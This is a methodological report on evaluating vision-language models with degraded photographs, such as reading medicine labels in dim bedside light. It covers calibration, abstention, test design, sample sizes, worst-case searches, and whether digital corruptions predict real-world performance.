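Some models do slightly better on damaged pictures. In *Demystifying the Visual Quality Paradox in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xing, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs with noise, two types of blur, snow and fog. On MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with figures, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a weak model by current standards, scored 23.3% with clean pictures and averaged 24.4% with damaged ones. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B scored 61.6% with clean pictures and did not improve with any type of damage, losing up to 8.7 points. On questions about text in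 photographs, which are much closer to reading a medicine label, all three models lost accuracy with every type of damage.

Xing and colleagues suggest that damage to an image may suppress irrelevant detail and so direct a model towards what matters, or that what makes an image good differs between people and models. On a set of science questions, LLaVA's attention became more concentrated as the damage increased. This fits the first explanation, but attention can also concentrate on the wrong part of an image.

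Chance could explain part of the pattern. Suppose damage makes a model replace one answer in ten with a random guess that has a 25% chance of being right. A model at 61.6% accuracy would fall to 57.9%, while one at 23.3% would rise to 23.5%, because few of the replaced answers were right. Saxena and colleagues also found gains of less than half a point on some mild corruptions, which they say may be noise.

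Some gains are harder to dismiss. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) asked five small models to choose the name of an object in a marked box from four options. SmolVLM2 improved from 85% on clean pictures to 89% in light artificial fog, well above the level of guessing. The other four models, which started at 96% or higher, did not improve noticeably.

A four-way table helps interpret such cases. A one-point gain could come from 1% of answers improving and none getting worse, or from 11% improving and 10% getting worse. In the second case, the model is not robust, because many users would lose answers they used to get.

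### Calibration

A system whose accuracy falls beside the bed does less harm if its confidence falls too. A model is well calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies, for instance 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, N is the total number, and the other two terms are the group's accuracy and average confidence.

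A model's confidence can be measured from the number it gives when asked how sure it is (stated confidence) or from the probabilities it assigned to the words or options in its answer (internal confidence). *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two on 100 food photographs with six types of simulated phone damage. Qwen2-VL-2B, an old and small model, stated an average confidence between 87% and 90% under every condition. On clean photographs it was right 99% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) was low. On the darkest photographs it was right 22% of the time but still stated 87% confidence, for an ECE of 0.65.

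The low ECE on clean pictures was thus a coincidence, since a confidence score that never changes cannot show which answers are wrong. AUROC, which HalDec-Bench uses to evaluate error detectors, directly measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Condition | Accuracy | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 0.49 | 0.92 |
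| Strong glare | 87% | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Moderate darkness | 92% | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The clean result, 99% accuracy on 100 answers, includes only one error, which is too few to judge a warning signal, though Ferdous treats the result as statistically robust. The glare and moderate darkness results, with 13 and 8 errors, point the same way and are better evidence that internal confidence was the more useful of the two signals. In severe darkness, with 78 errors, it no longer had that advantage.

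Recalibrating confidence on clean pictures can make calibration worse on dark ones. Ferdous adjusted the stated confidence with temperature scaling, a standard correction, fitted on clean pictures. The fitted temperature of 0.5 in effect squares the odds. A confidence of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, becomes odds of 81 to 1, or about 99%, which almost perfectly matches the accuracy on clean pictures. But a confidence of 87% on dark pictures becomes about 98%, and the ECE on those pictures rose from 0.65 to 0.76.

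Fauzan and Surya found the same failure in simulated fog. They used an estimated depth for every pixel to express the fog as visibility in metres. Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% on clean pictures to 74% at about 16 metres and to 25%, which is chance level, at 4 metres. At 2 metres, its internal confidence was still 81% and its stated confidence 90%. These distances depend on depth estimates that nobody has checked for these pictures. The standard fog levels in ImageNet-C correspond to roughly 55 to 110 metres on this scale. The models were still nearly as accurate at those levels as on clean pictures, so a test that used only those levels would have missed the problem.

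All these models are small. In *Know What You do not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) tested three larger commercial models of the time and found that they were overconfident in most experiments and estimated their own uncertainty less well as corruption increased. Testing is needed to establish whether the leading models of late 2026 do the same at the bedside.

### Answering less and erring less

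Confidence is useful if the system can decline when it is low. Raising the threshold reduces both coverage, the share of captures it answers, and usually the error rate among its answers. Take 100 legible bedside captures, of which a system would read 80 correctly if it always answered:

| System answers when confidence is | Captures answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
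| Any value | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| At least 70% | 80 | 8 | 10% |
| At least 90% | 50 | 2 | 4% |

The right threshold depends on how harmful an error would be. If a tenfold dose error is as bad as 100 extra photographs, as in the earlier weighting, the system should answer only when the chance of such an error is below 1%. None of the thresholds in this table is clearly safe enough. Because R counts a refusal on a legible label as a failure, testers should report coverage and the error rate alongside R.

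A confidence threshold chosen in good conditions may not work in bad ones. In Fauzan and Surya's test, when visibility in fog or simulated water was 16 metres or less, Qwen3-VL-2B was right in only 45% of the cases where its internal confidence was at least 90%. InternVL3.5-2B was right in 50% of such cases and Gemma-4-E2B in 46%. Testers therefore need to calculate coverage and error separately for each test condition.

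Giving the models an option to decline worked better than reading their confidence, but the wording mattered. In fog with 8 metres of visibility, Qwen3-VL-2B chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" on 85% of questions, but declined on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". SmolVLM2 also chose the longer wording on 96% of clean pictures, so its refusals were useless as a warning. The question format had an even larger effect. When asked a yes/no question, such as whether the object was a dog, the other four models declined at most 10% of the time at 8 metres and mostly answered "No".

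### Asking models to predict their own weaknesses

Testers might save work by asking a model in advance how well it would perform on blurred or cluttered images. Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tried this with 27 open models and six commercial ones, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They showed each model three example questions at a given level of image damage and asked what percentage of 100 similar questions it would answer correctly. Then they measured its actual accuracy at each level.

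Most models misjudged how much their accuracy would change, underestimating the drop in some tests and overestimating it in others. As pictures grew more crowded, all 27 open models expected their counting accuracy to fall less than it did, and 22 expected nearly the same accuracy for 21 to 50 objects as for one to three. With blur, 23 of the 25 open models in that test expected too large a drop, and 18 did when parts of the picture were covered. Many predicted that they would get nothing right, but lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions kept their actual scores above zero. Part of this error therefore comes from the test format and is little evidence of what the models can see.

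In nearly every case, the average drop of the other models predicted a model's drop better than the model's own prediction did. The best commercial models' predictions were almost as accurate as that average. Across blur, compression, covering and noise, GPT-6.1 Terra's predictions were 2 points further from the truth than the average and Claude Sonnet 5.5's were 3 points further, compared with 15 for the typical open model. In counting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted its own drop much better than the average of the others did, because it handled crowded pictures unusually well.

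Kim and Moon got more information by having each model answer a few questions and averaging the probability it gave to its own answers, without telling it whether it was right. This average gave some indication of where a model was weaker than others, including how much worse it did at lower resolution, though the correlation for resolution was only 0.23. It may help a tester decide which conditions to examine first, but it can't replace marking the answers.

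### Products that give no probabilities

Most of these measures need the model's probabilities, which a finished product may not provide. Some commercial models return them to developers (GPT-6.1 Terra did in Kim and Moon's test), but an app or a pair of glasses usually gives only its reply. The four-way table still works in that case because it needs only the answers.

With **repeated sampling**, the tester asks the system the same question about the same image many times. If it answers "5 mg" 14 times out of 20 and "50 mg" six times, the tester can use 70% and 30% as estimates of the probabilities. On a small set of questions, Sui and colleagues obtained an average RAS of −0.036 for Qwen3-VL-Plus this way and −0.037 from its actual probabilities. The method requires some randomness in the system's replies and many times as many queries. Like any measure of consistency, it also can't detect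 a mistake that the system makes every time.

Any system that accepts follow-up questions can state its confidence as a number, but the number depends on how the tester asks. Fauzan and Surya tried three wordings on Qwen3-VL-2B in the thickest fog, where it was only guessing. It gave 90% with the original wording, 73% when asked how likely its answer was to be correct, and 96% when told to give a low number if the image was too unclear.

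**Requests for another photograph.** For someone holding a medicine box, a request to retake the photograph may be the most useful signal. *Losing the Plot* (2025) counted how often three commercial models, now old, flagged the poor quality of damaged charts or requested a clean copy. Claude Sonnet 4 did so 25 times under strong motion blur, when its accuracy fell from 76% to 45%, but only once under a strong change of contrast, when its accuracy fell to 57%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at most twice under strong noise, when its accuracy fell by 21 points. The models seem to have recognised blur as a fault much more readily than other damage that also led to wrong answers.

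A count of requests for another picture means little unless the tester separates legible captures from illegible ones. For the bedside photographs, the tester should report how often the system asks for another picture when the label is illegible, and how often it asks needlessly when the label is legible. The tester should also check whether the request would help. "Turn on a light" helps if the room is dark, but not if the owner has photographed the back of the box.

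## Choosing test conditions and the number of objects

Which photographs a tester should take, and of how many objects, depends on what the test is for.

### Average, conditional and worst-case performance

Suppose people use a label-reading app by day 90% of the time, when it reads 98% of labels correctly, and at night 10% of the time, when it reads 60% correctly. A tester could report three figures:

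- **Average performance**, over actual use, is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. This is the best guide to how often users as a group will get a right answer.
- **Conditional performance**, in a named condition, is 60% at night. Someone who takes tablets at bedtime needs this figure.
- **Worst-case performance** is the lowest accuracy within stated limits, such as 5 to 500 lux and up to 45 degrees from head-on. A lamp just behind the box might bring it down to 20%.

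Average accuracy can rise even when night-time accuracy falls. For example, an app update that raised daytime accuracy to 99% and lowered night-time accuracy to 55% would increase the average to 94.6%.

A worst case means nothing without its limits, since every system fails in a dark enough room. The limits should also exclude unanswerable captures.

Measured accuracy also depends on whether the tester looks for the worst condition overall or for each object separately. For example, the app might misread a different 4% of the boxes at each of 25 camera angles, so that it misreads every box exactly once. Accuracy is then 96% at every angle and on average, but zero if the tester picks the worst angle for each box.

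### Estimating the mix of conditions

To find the weights for the average, the tester can ask a sample of users to share a week of photographs and then sort them by condition. If the photographs still have their metadata, N²/(t · ISO), where N is the f-number and t the exposure time, gives a rough measure of the light in the scene, as long as the camera exposes for the same image brightness each time. A photograph at f/1.8, 1/100 s and ISO 100 implies about 107 times as much light as one at f/1.8, 1/15 s and ISO 1600. Merged frames and very pale or dark objects make this estimate less accurate, so it can separate bright scenes from dim ones but can't replace a light meter.

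In the example, the average falls by 3.8 points for every ten-point increase in the night-time share of use. If 20 of 200 shared photographs were taken at night, the 95% confidence interval for the night-time share runs from about 6% to 14%, so the average could be from 92.6% to 95.8%. The range is wider if a few people took most of the photographs.

The weights for R should count only answerable captures. If people can read 95% of the daytime photographs but only half of the night-time ones, night-time captures make up 5.5% of the answerable ones, and R rises to 95.9%. Users' habits can also make a system look better than it is. People who have learned that an app fails at night may stop using it then, so their photographs will contain few night scenes. Asking users when they would like to use the app can reveal this.

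The test itself doesn't have to follow the mix. Suppose the tester can afford 200 captures, each of a different box:

| Captures by day and night | Margin of error, average | Margin of error, night |
|---|---|---|
| 180 and 20, as in actual use | ±2.8 points | ±21 points |
| 100 and 100, weighted afterwards | ±2.6 points | ±10 points |

Taking extra night-time photographs halves the uncertainty in the night-time result without making the overall average less certain. The margins of error assume that the tester knows the exact mix of conditions.

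### Full grids, fractions and random samples

Testing five lights, five angles, three distances and three cameras in every combination takes 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 captures per object, or 22,500 for 100 objects. Smaller designs avoid most of these captures but reveal less about interactions between factors, such as glare that appears only at certain combinations of lamp and camera position.

| Design | Captures per object | Interactions it can detect |
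|---|---|---|
| Full grid | 225 | All of them, given enough objects |
| Covering array for triples | 75 | Failures that need up to three particular settings, seen at least once |
| Covering array for pairs | 25 | Failures that need up to two particular settings, seen at least once |
| Half fraction, two values per factor | 8 | Pairs of factors, but mixed up with other pairs |
| Random sample | 20, for example | Those that enough of the captures happen to include |

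Fractional designs are the classical way to save work. In *Fractional Factorial Designs*, a set of lecture slides, Rocke (2025) describes a chemical experiment with four factors in eight runs instead of 16. The same plan for a medicine label looks like this:

| Capture | Light | Angle | Distance | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bright | Straight | Near | New |
| 2 | Dim | Straight | Near | Old |
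| 3 | Bright | Slanted | Near | Old |
| 4 | Dim | Slanted | Near | New |
| 5 | Bright | Straight | Far | Old |
| 6 | Dim | Straight | Far | New |
| 7 | Bright | Slanted | Far | New |
| 8 | Dim | Slanted | Far | Old |

Each value appears four times, so the tester can estimate each factor's effect separately. But the tester can't separate the interaction between light and angle from the one between distance and camera. In captures 1, 4, 5 and 8, light and angle are either both easy or both difficult, and so are distance and camera.

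Suppose accuracy is 90% but falls to 50% whenever the light is dim and the label is slanted. The tester will find a 20-point drop for light, another for angle, and none for distance or camera, which suggests that the combination of light and angle is responsible. If distance and camera have effects of their own, the tester can no longer identify the pair this way.

Fractional factorial designs assume that single factors and pairs usually matter most and that larger combinations matter little, which ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* calls the sparsity of effects principle. This assumption is risky for glare, which also depends on surface gloss and so involves three factors.

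A covering array is a set of tests that includes every combination of two (or three, or more) settings at least once. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) promotes this method for testing software. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, its studies from 1999 to 2004 found that one or two parameters caused most software failures and that nearly all failures involved six or fewer. Nobody seems to have shown that the same is true of VLMs.

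NIST (2019) contrasts software tests, which a program passes or fails, with classical experiments on continuous quantities. A VLM's answer is right or wrong, but unlike with ordinary software, the chance of a right answer can decline gradually. If a model misreads 30% of labels that are both dim and slanted, a single capture of one box under those conditions will probably miss the problem. The tester therefore has to repeat the array on many objects, then follow up each failure by changing one factor at a time.

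For autonomous systems, NIST also suggests measuring which combinations of inputs an existing test already covers. Doing this for field photographs would show a tester which combinations to add in the studio.

Random sampling is the simplest way to estimate an average. If the tester draws a different 20 of the 225 combinations for each of 100 objects, every pairing of a light with an angle gets about 80 captures, but each full combination gets only about nine. That is enough data to find a large interaction between light and angle, but not one that occurs only at a particular distance with a particular camera. A sensible compromise is to sample at random for the average and also test a few glossy boxes under every pairing of light and angle, which takes 25 captures per box at one distance with one camera.

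### How many objects a paired test needs

Suppose 12% of answers turn from right to wrong between desk and bedside and 5% turn from wrong to right, roughly the rates in BENCH-C's four-way table. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no difference. The manual for Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a command in a statistics program, gives the standard formula, which is approximately

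n = [ 1.96 · √(b + c) + 0.84 · √(b + c − (b − c)²) ]² / (b − c)²

where b is the share that turns wrong and c the share that turns right. With b = 0.12 and c = 0.05, n is about 270 objects. If only 9% of answers turn wrong, the drop shrinks from seven points to four, and the number of objects rises to about 685.

The tester then applies McNemar's test, which uses only the answers that changed. If B answers turned wrong and C turned right, the difference is significant at the 5% level when (B − C)² / (B + C) is above 3.84. With 270 objects, the expected counts are about 32 and 14, which give 7.0. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "exact conditional" version has considerably less power than the ordinary one, so a tester who plans with this formula should not switch to it later.

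Pairing, or testing the same objects in every condition, greatly reduces the number of objects needed. Without it, a test would need about 800 objects per condition to detect a drop like BENCH-C's, from about 52% accuracy on clean pictures to 45% on corrupted ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends pairing for the same reason when comparing two language models on the same questions.

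The 270 boxes have to be readable in photographs taken under both conditions. If people can read only 60% of the bedside photographs, the tester has to start with about 450 boxes.

Randomness in the system's replies also adds noise. The tester can reduce it by asking about each photograph several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's hypothetical example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The gain is smaller for systems that usually give the same answer each time.

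Testing many conditions makes false alarms more likely. If a tester compares 20 conditions with the desk and none of them has any effect, tests at the 5% level will still produce one significant result on average. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, therefore corrects for every comparison it runs, not just those a user might report. Before taking any photographs, testers can also name the few comparisons that matter.

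### Many photographs of few objects

Photographs of the same box are not independent. A box with tiny grey print will be difficult in all of them, and one with large black print will be easy. If a tester takes m captures of each of N objects, and the results for one object have a correlation of ρ, the captures carry as much information about average accuracy as

N · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5:

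| Objects | Captures of each | Total captures | Equivalent independent captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 190 |
| 100 | 225 | 22,500 | 199 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2,000 | 1,333 |

Increasing the number of captures per box from 20 to the full grid of 225 barely improves the precision of the average. The full grid can still be worthwhile for studying interactions between test conditions, because the tester compares each box with itself, which cancels out that box's general difficulty.

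Miller illustrates this with DROP, a reading test that has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

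The remedy is to treat the object as the unit of analysis. A tester can draw whole boxes at random from the data, with all their captures, recalculate the result, and repeat this a few thousand times to obtain a confidence interval. Boxes can also form clusters, so ten medicines from one manufacturer with the same typeface and layout may provide little more information than one.

### When nothing goes wrong

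A perfect score also has a margin of error. If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of no failures in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%, so 300 correct answers out of 300 are still compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. In general, if there are no failures in n trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this "rule of three" for drug trials in which nobody had a given side effect. It also advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. For VLMs, this means checking that the scoring would have caught a wrong dose.

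A rate of 1% is high for an error as serious as a tenfold dose. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 independent captures with no such error. If the 300 flawless captures are 20 photographs of each of 15 boxes, and results for the same box have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 are equivalent to about 29 independent captures and the limit is roughly 10%.

### Searching for the worst case

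The lowest score in a grid of test conditions is an unreliable estimate of worst-case accuracy. Suppose a system has a true accuracy of 90% in all 225 conditions, and the tester takes 20 independent captures in each. There is a 92% probability that at least one condition will score 70% or lower by chance alone. The tester therefore has to retest the lowest-scoring condition with new objects before reporting it as the worst.

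Two related works from ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference, searched for the worst condition for each picture separately. In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) varied the position, brightness and spread of artificial lights in 300 ordinary photographs, using software to relight them. In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the rotation, position and size of the main object, again by generating new pictures. Both compared the worst variations they found with random ones:

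| What varied | Model and task | Original pictures | Random variation | Worst found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | OpenCLIP, naming objects | 97% | 71% | 46% |
| Light | EVA-CLIP, naming objects | 98% | 93% | 84% |
| Light | LLaVA-1.6, answering questions | 64% | 50% | 43% |
| Object's pose | OpenCLIP, naming objects | 98% | 63% | 18% |
| Object's pose | GPT-4o, answering questions | 75% | 56% | 50% |

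The worst pose hurt OpenCLIP, a version of CLIP, far more than a random one did. For the two VLMs, both now old, random variation accounted for most of the drop: 14 of 21 points for LLaVA-1.6 and 19 of 25 for GPT-4o. Their scores in the true worst case may be lower, because the searches targeted CLIP-type visual encoders, not the complete VLMs.

Some of these drops could come from the software used to make the pictures. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of Liu and colleagues' pictures for OpenCLIP on a four-point scale. The originals averaged 3.65, the randomly relit versions 2.56 and the worst cases 2.11. Liu and colleagues did not check their results with real lamps and photographs, so the experiment is weak evidence about how much real light would matter.

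Ruan and colleagues checked whether poses that their software found to be difficult also caused failures in real footage. They filmed 12 real objects, including a shoe, a laptop and a traffic light, in those poses and collected 3,807 frames. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 100% for ordinary poses, 0% on generated pictures of the difficult poses and 51.3% on the real frames. LLaVA-1.5, another old VLM, fell from 83.3% to 33.6% on multiple-choice questions. Unusual poses therefore cause failures in the physical world, but testing OpenCLIP only on generated pictures would have overstated its failure rate. Ruan and colleagues attribute the gap between generated and real images to differences in the data and changes in the camera.

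The 51.3% is also much less precise than one would expect from 3,807 frames, because accuracy varies widely between objects. The supplement to *AdvDreamer Unveils* reports OpenCLIP's accuracy for each object, from 0% for a water jug to 100% for the shoe. If the frames were independent, the margin of error would be under two points, but treating the object as the unit gives a 95% interval of about 27% to 76%. The upper end is still well below the 100% accuracy in ordinary poses.

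Ruan and colleagues also assembled MM3DTBench, a set of 215 difficult examples that mixes generated pictures with real frames. They tested 13 VLMs from 2024 or earlier on multiple-choice and open questions about what an object is. GPT-4o did best with an average of 58.4%, while Claude 3 scored 30.0%. The benchmark gives no scores for the same objects in ordinary poses. Readers therefore can't tell how much of each model's failure comes from the pose, which makes the benchmark better for comparing models than for measuring robustness.

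### Are such cases too rare to matter?

One could object that a search through thousands of lights and poses will always find a failure that no user would meet. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, which studies robots that follow spoken or written directions, similarly criticizes earlier tests for using strange artificial textures, and uses ordinary indoor lighting instead.

Ruan and colleagues' own results partly support the objection. When they drew ten poses from the region around the worst one for each picture, OpenCLIP's accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 18% at the worst pose and 63% for random poses. The 18% therefore seems to apply to a narrow range of poses that a user would rarely encounter.

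But a condition that is rare overall can be routine for one user or robot. Someone whose only bedside lamp stands behind the medicine box will get the same glare every night, and a robot with a fixed camera may approach a shelf from the same bad angle all day. Rare conditions can also cause many errors when an app has many users. If one photograph in 1,000 has the bad lamp position and the app misreads half of those, it will make 500 errors in every million photographs. Someone who deliberately places text or light in a scene can also cause failures that average tests miss, as Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) showed with light and robots in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*.

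The objection is a good reason not to use a worst-case score as a product's headline figure, but the search is still useful. When it finds a bad lamp position, the tester can photograph new boxes there with a real camera, move the lamp a few centimetres in each direction to see how far the problem extends, and check field photographs for how often users' lamps stand in that area. If the area is large or lamps often stand in it, it should become a named condition with its own accuracy figure.

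## Whether digital benchmarks predict physical performance

Photographing 270 medicine boxes at a desk and again beside a bed takes days, whereas software can darken 270 stored pictures in seconds. If the edited pictures led to the same conclusions, testers would hardly need a camera. The case for using them as a substitute rests on four premises:

1. Models rank in the same order on edited pictures as on photographs taken in bad conditions.
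2. Each digital corruption stands for its physical counterpart, so a score in digital fog reveals how a model copes with real fog.
3. Severity levels match physical amounts, so "level 3" corresponds to some number of lux or metres of visibility.
4. The same errors occur, equally often and on the same objects.

The first premise is enough to choose the best of several models, but estimating how often a model will misread a label at night requires the others.

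### Real snow and digital snow

The largest direct comparison comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. They list 26 models, designed between 2015 and 2023 and all trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street photographs.

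Each model labelled two sets of pictures. The first was Cityscapes photographs altered with the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, all at level 3 of 5 because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong. The second was ACDC (the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences), a set of street photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. For each type of object, the main score is the area where the model's labels and the correct ones agree, divided by the area that either covers, and these scores are then averaged across types. The table shows how closely the models' digital and real scores correlated, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

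| Digital corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The first row supports the first premise, since models that did better on edited pictures generally did better on photographs of actual bad weather. Two other accuracy measures gave similar results. Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, also found a high correlation between segmentation models' performance on AI-generated scenes and on real ones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) repeats the ACDC analysis and, like Agnihotri and colleagues, infers that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather, but the fog and night results are a good reason to keep doing so.

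All these correlations are rough. If the 26 models were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.89 for the average, and from −0.04 to 0.65 for fog. Many of the models are variants of the same design, so the real uncertainty is larger.

General ability could also explain much of the 0.759 correlation. A model that labels clear streets well will tend to label snowy ones well, whether the snow is real or digital. If accuracy on clear pictures correlated at 0.87 with each of the two scores, and the scores had nothing else in common, they would still correlate with each other at 0.87 × 0.87 ≈ 0.76. The analysis doesn't separate general ability from robustness.

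### Subtracting general ability

An older study of 204 image classifiers did separate the two. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined "effective robustness" as

ρ = accuracy on new pictures − accuracy predicted from the standard test

Effective robustness is a classifier's accuracy on a new set of pictures minus the accuracy predicted from its score on the standard ImageNet pictures. The prediction comes from the trend among ordinary classifiers. If those that score 80% on the standard pictures usually score 69% on the new set, a classifier that scores 80% on the standard pictures and 71% on the new set has an effective robustness of 2 points.

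The new test sets contained unedited photographs. Researchers built one of them, ImageNetV2, by repeating ImageNet's original collection procedure. Another, ObjectNet, showed household objects at odd angles. Standard accuracy alone explained nearly all the differences in accuracy between ordinary classifiers on these two sets (r² of 1.00 and 0.95, respectively). After Taori and colleagues subtracted its effect, robustness to digital corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2. Several classifiers that resisted the corruptions well did little or no better on the new photographs than their standard accuracy predicted, and robustness to any single corruption did not consistently predict robustness on those photographs.

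This is strong evidence against treating digital robustness as robustness in general. It is weaker evidence about dim light or fog, because ImageNetV2 contains mostly ordinary pictures, which rarely test a classifier's tolerance of noise.

The results of the two studies are compatible. Scores on edited pictures can identify a model that is good overall without showing whether a developer's fix for blur or noise will help with real photographs.

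### Why VLMs may differ

The segmentation result may not carry over to VLMs for several reasons. A segmentation score averages over many pixels, so losing a small patch barely changes it, whereas a VLM's answer about a medicine label can depend on whether it detects the zero in "50 mg". A VLM can also produce a plausible strength from language alone. Finally, the 26 segmentation models were trained on one collection of street images taken in ordinary weather, while VLMs are trained on vast collections that already include night scenes, fog and poor-quality JPEGs.

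Models whose designs span eight years are easy to rank correctly. A tester choosing between three leading VLMs a few points apart has a much harder task, and a correlation of 0.76 across a wide range of models gives little assurance that a digital benchmark will rank those three correctly on physical performance.

The best evidence on VLM rankings comes from RealityBench, where model rankings on rendered frames had correlations of 0.63 to 0.79 with rankings on real photographs. Perrault and colleagues know of no earlier study that compared VLM rankings this way. They tested 22 of their 26 models on the real photographs, 84 of which showed tape measures. The three kinds of question had the same order of difficulty on rendered and real images. However, the study compared tasks rather than levels of image degradation, and it did not control for the models' general ability.

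Results from document reading suggest that digital benchmarks may be a poor guide to physical performance. In *Real5-OmniDocBench*, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recaptured all 1,355 pages of a digital benchmark in five ways: scanned, bent, shown on a screen, badly lit and at an angle. Scans are the closest of the five to the digital originals. Across the 20 systems in their results, the rank correlation between scores on scanned pages and scores on pages photographed at an angle is only about 0.59.

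| System | Scanned | At an angle |
|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 94.7 | 92.7 |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 92.1 | 81.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR 2 | 89.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 89.5 | 89.5 |

DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini-3 Pro score almost the same on scanned pages, but their scores differ by 28 points out of 100 on pages photographed at an angle. A benchmark of clean pages would not have shown this difference. Cui and colleagues did not test digitally slanted pages, so it is unknown whether those would show it. Their comparison also changes the device, from a scanner to a phone, and the top-scoring system is from their own company.

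### Fog that ignores distance

The correlations for fog and night weaken the second premise. In the ACDC comparison, scores on images with digital frost predicted performance in real fog better than scores on images with digital fog did. With so few models this could be chance, but the result gives testers no reason to assume that digital fog is the best stand-in for real fog.

Digital fog may predict performance in real fog poorly because it usually covers the whole picture with a uniform layer, regardless of distance. In real fog, each metre of air removes a fixed share of the remaining contrast. If visibility is 50 metres, defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, a car 5 metres away keeps 74% of its contrast and one 100 metres away keeps 0.25%. Under a digital layer of 60% opacity, both cars keep 40%. A model could therefore do well on such pictures and still miss distant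 cars in real fog.

The comparison between brightness and night is flawed because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter. The 0.270 therefore shows how poorly overexposure predicts performance in the dark. It does not measure how well a formula that removes light and adds sensor noise, such as the one in DarkQA, would predict it. That formula may well do better, but Park and colleagues did not compare models' answers on its pictures with their answers on real dark photographs.

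Appearance is also an unreliable guide. The snow corruption has the highest correlation in the table, although Agnihotri and colleagues note that it looks different from real snow to a person. Images can also look alike for different reasons. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) give the example of blur, which can come from missed focus, movement or a phone's noise removal. Blur from missed focus depends on distance, movement smears the image in one direction, and noise removal often softens the whole image evenly. They warn that a system that copes with standard Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from missed focus or movement.

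Research on VLMs often takes the second premise for granted. In *VisMoDAI*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) test image captions with 16 digital corruptions. They use Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of robustness, which depends on how often each corruption occurs in the real world. But nobody can say how often "brightness" occurs without first deciding which physical event it represents.

### Levels without units

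Becker and colleagues also measured how much each level of a corruption changes a picture. The table shows some of their results in decibels. A higher number means a smaller change, and a drop of 10 decibels means the squared difference between pixel values is ten times larger.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 28.1 | 26.7 | 24.4 |
| Gaussian noise | 22.3 | 15.8 | 10.6 |
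| Fog | 13.9 | 12.3 | 11.8 |
| Frost | 12.4 | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Elastic warping | 14.4 | 18.7 | 18.2 |

By this measure, the mildest fog changes a picture about 11 times as much as the strongest JPEG compression, and elastic warping changes it more at level 1 than at level 5. The ACDC study's average over 15 corruptions at level 3 therefore combines very unequal amounts of damage. Two programs can also apply different strengths of a corruption under the same name and level, as Becker and colleagues show for two versions of Gaussian blur.

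Decibels don't solve the problem, because they measure neither difficulty nor anything physical. Lightening a whole picture changes every pixel but may leave the print easy to read. The calculation also needs a clean copy of the same picture, which doesn't exist for most photographs taken in bad conditions.

Recent tests of VLMs still use arbitrary scales. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets fog by an opacity of 40% to 80% and glare by a radius of 150 to 300 pixels, so glare of the same radius covers a larger share of a small image than of a large one. In *DUALVISION* (2026), which adds infrared images to a VLM, the team chose the strengths of blur, darkness and fog by eye.

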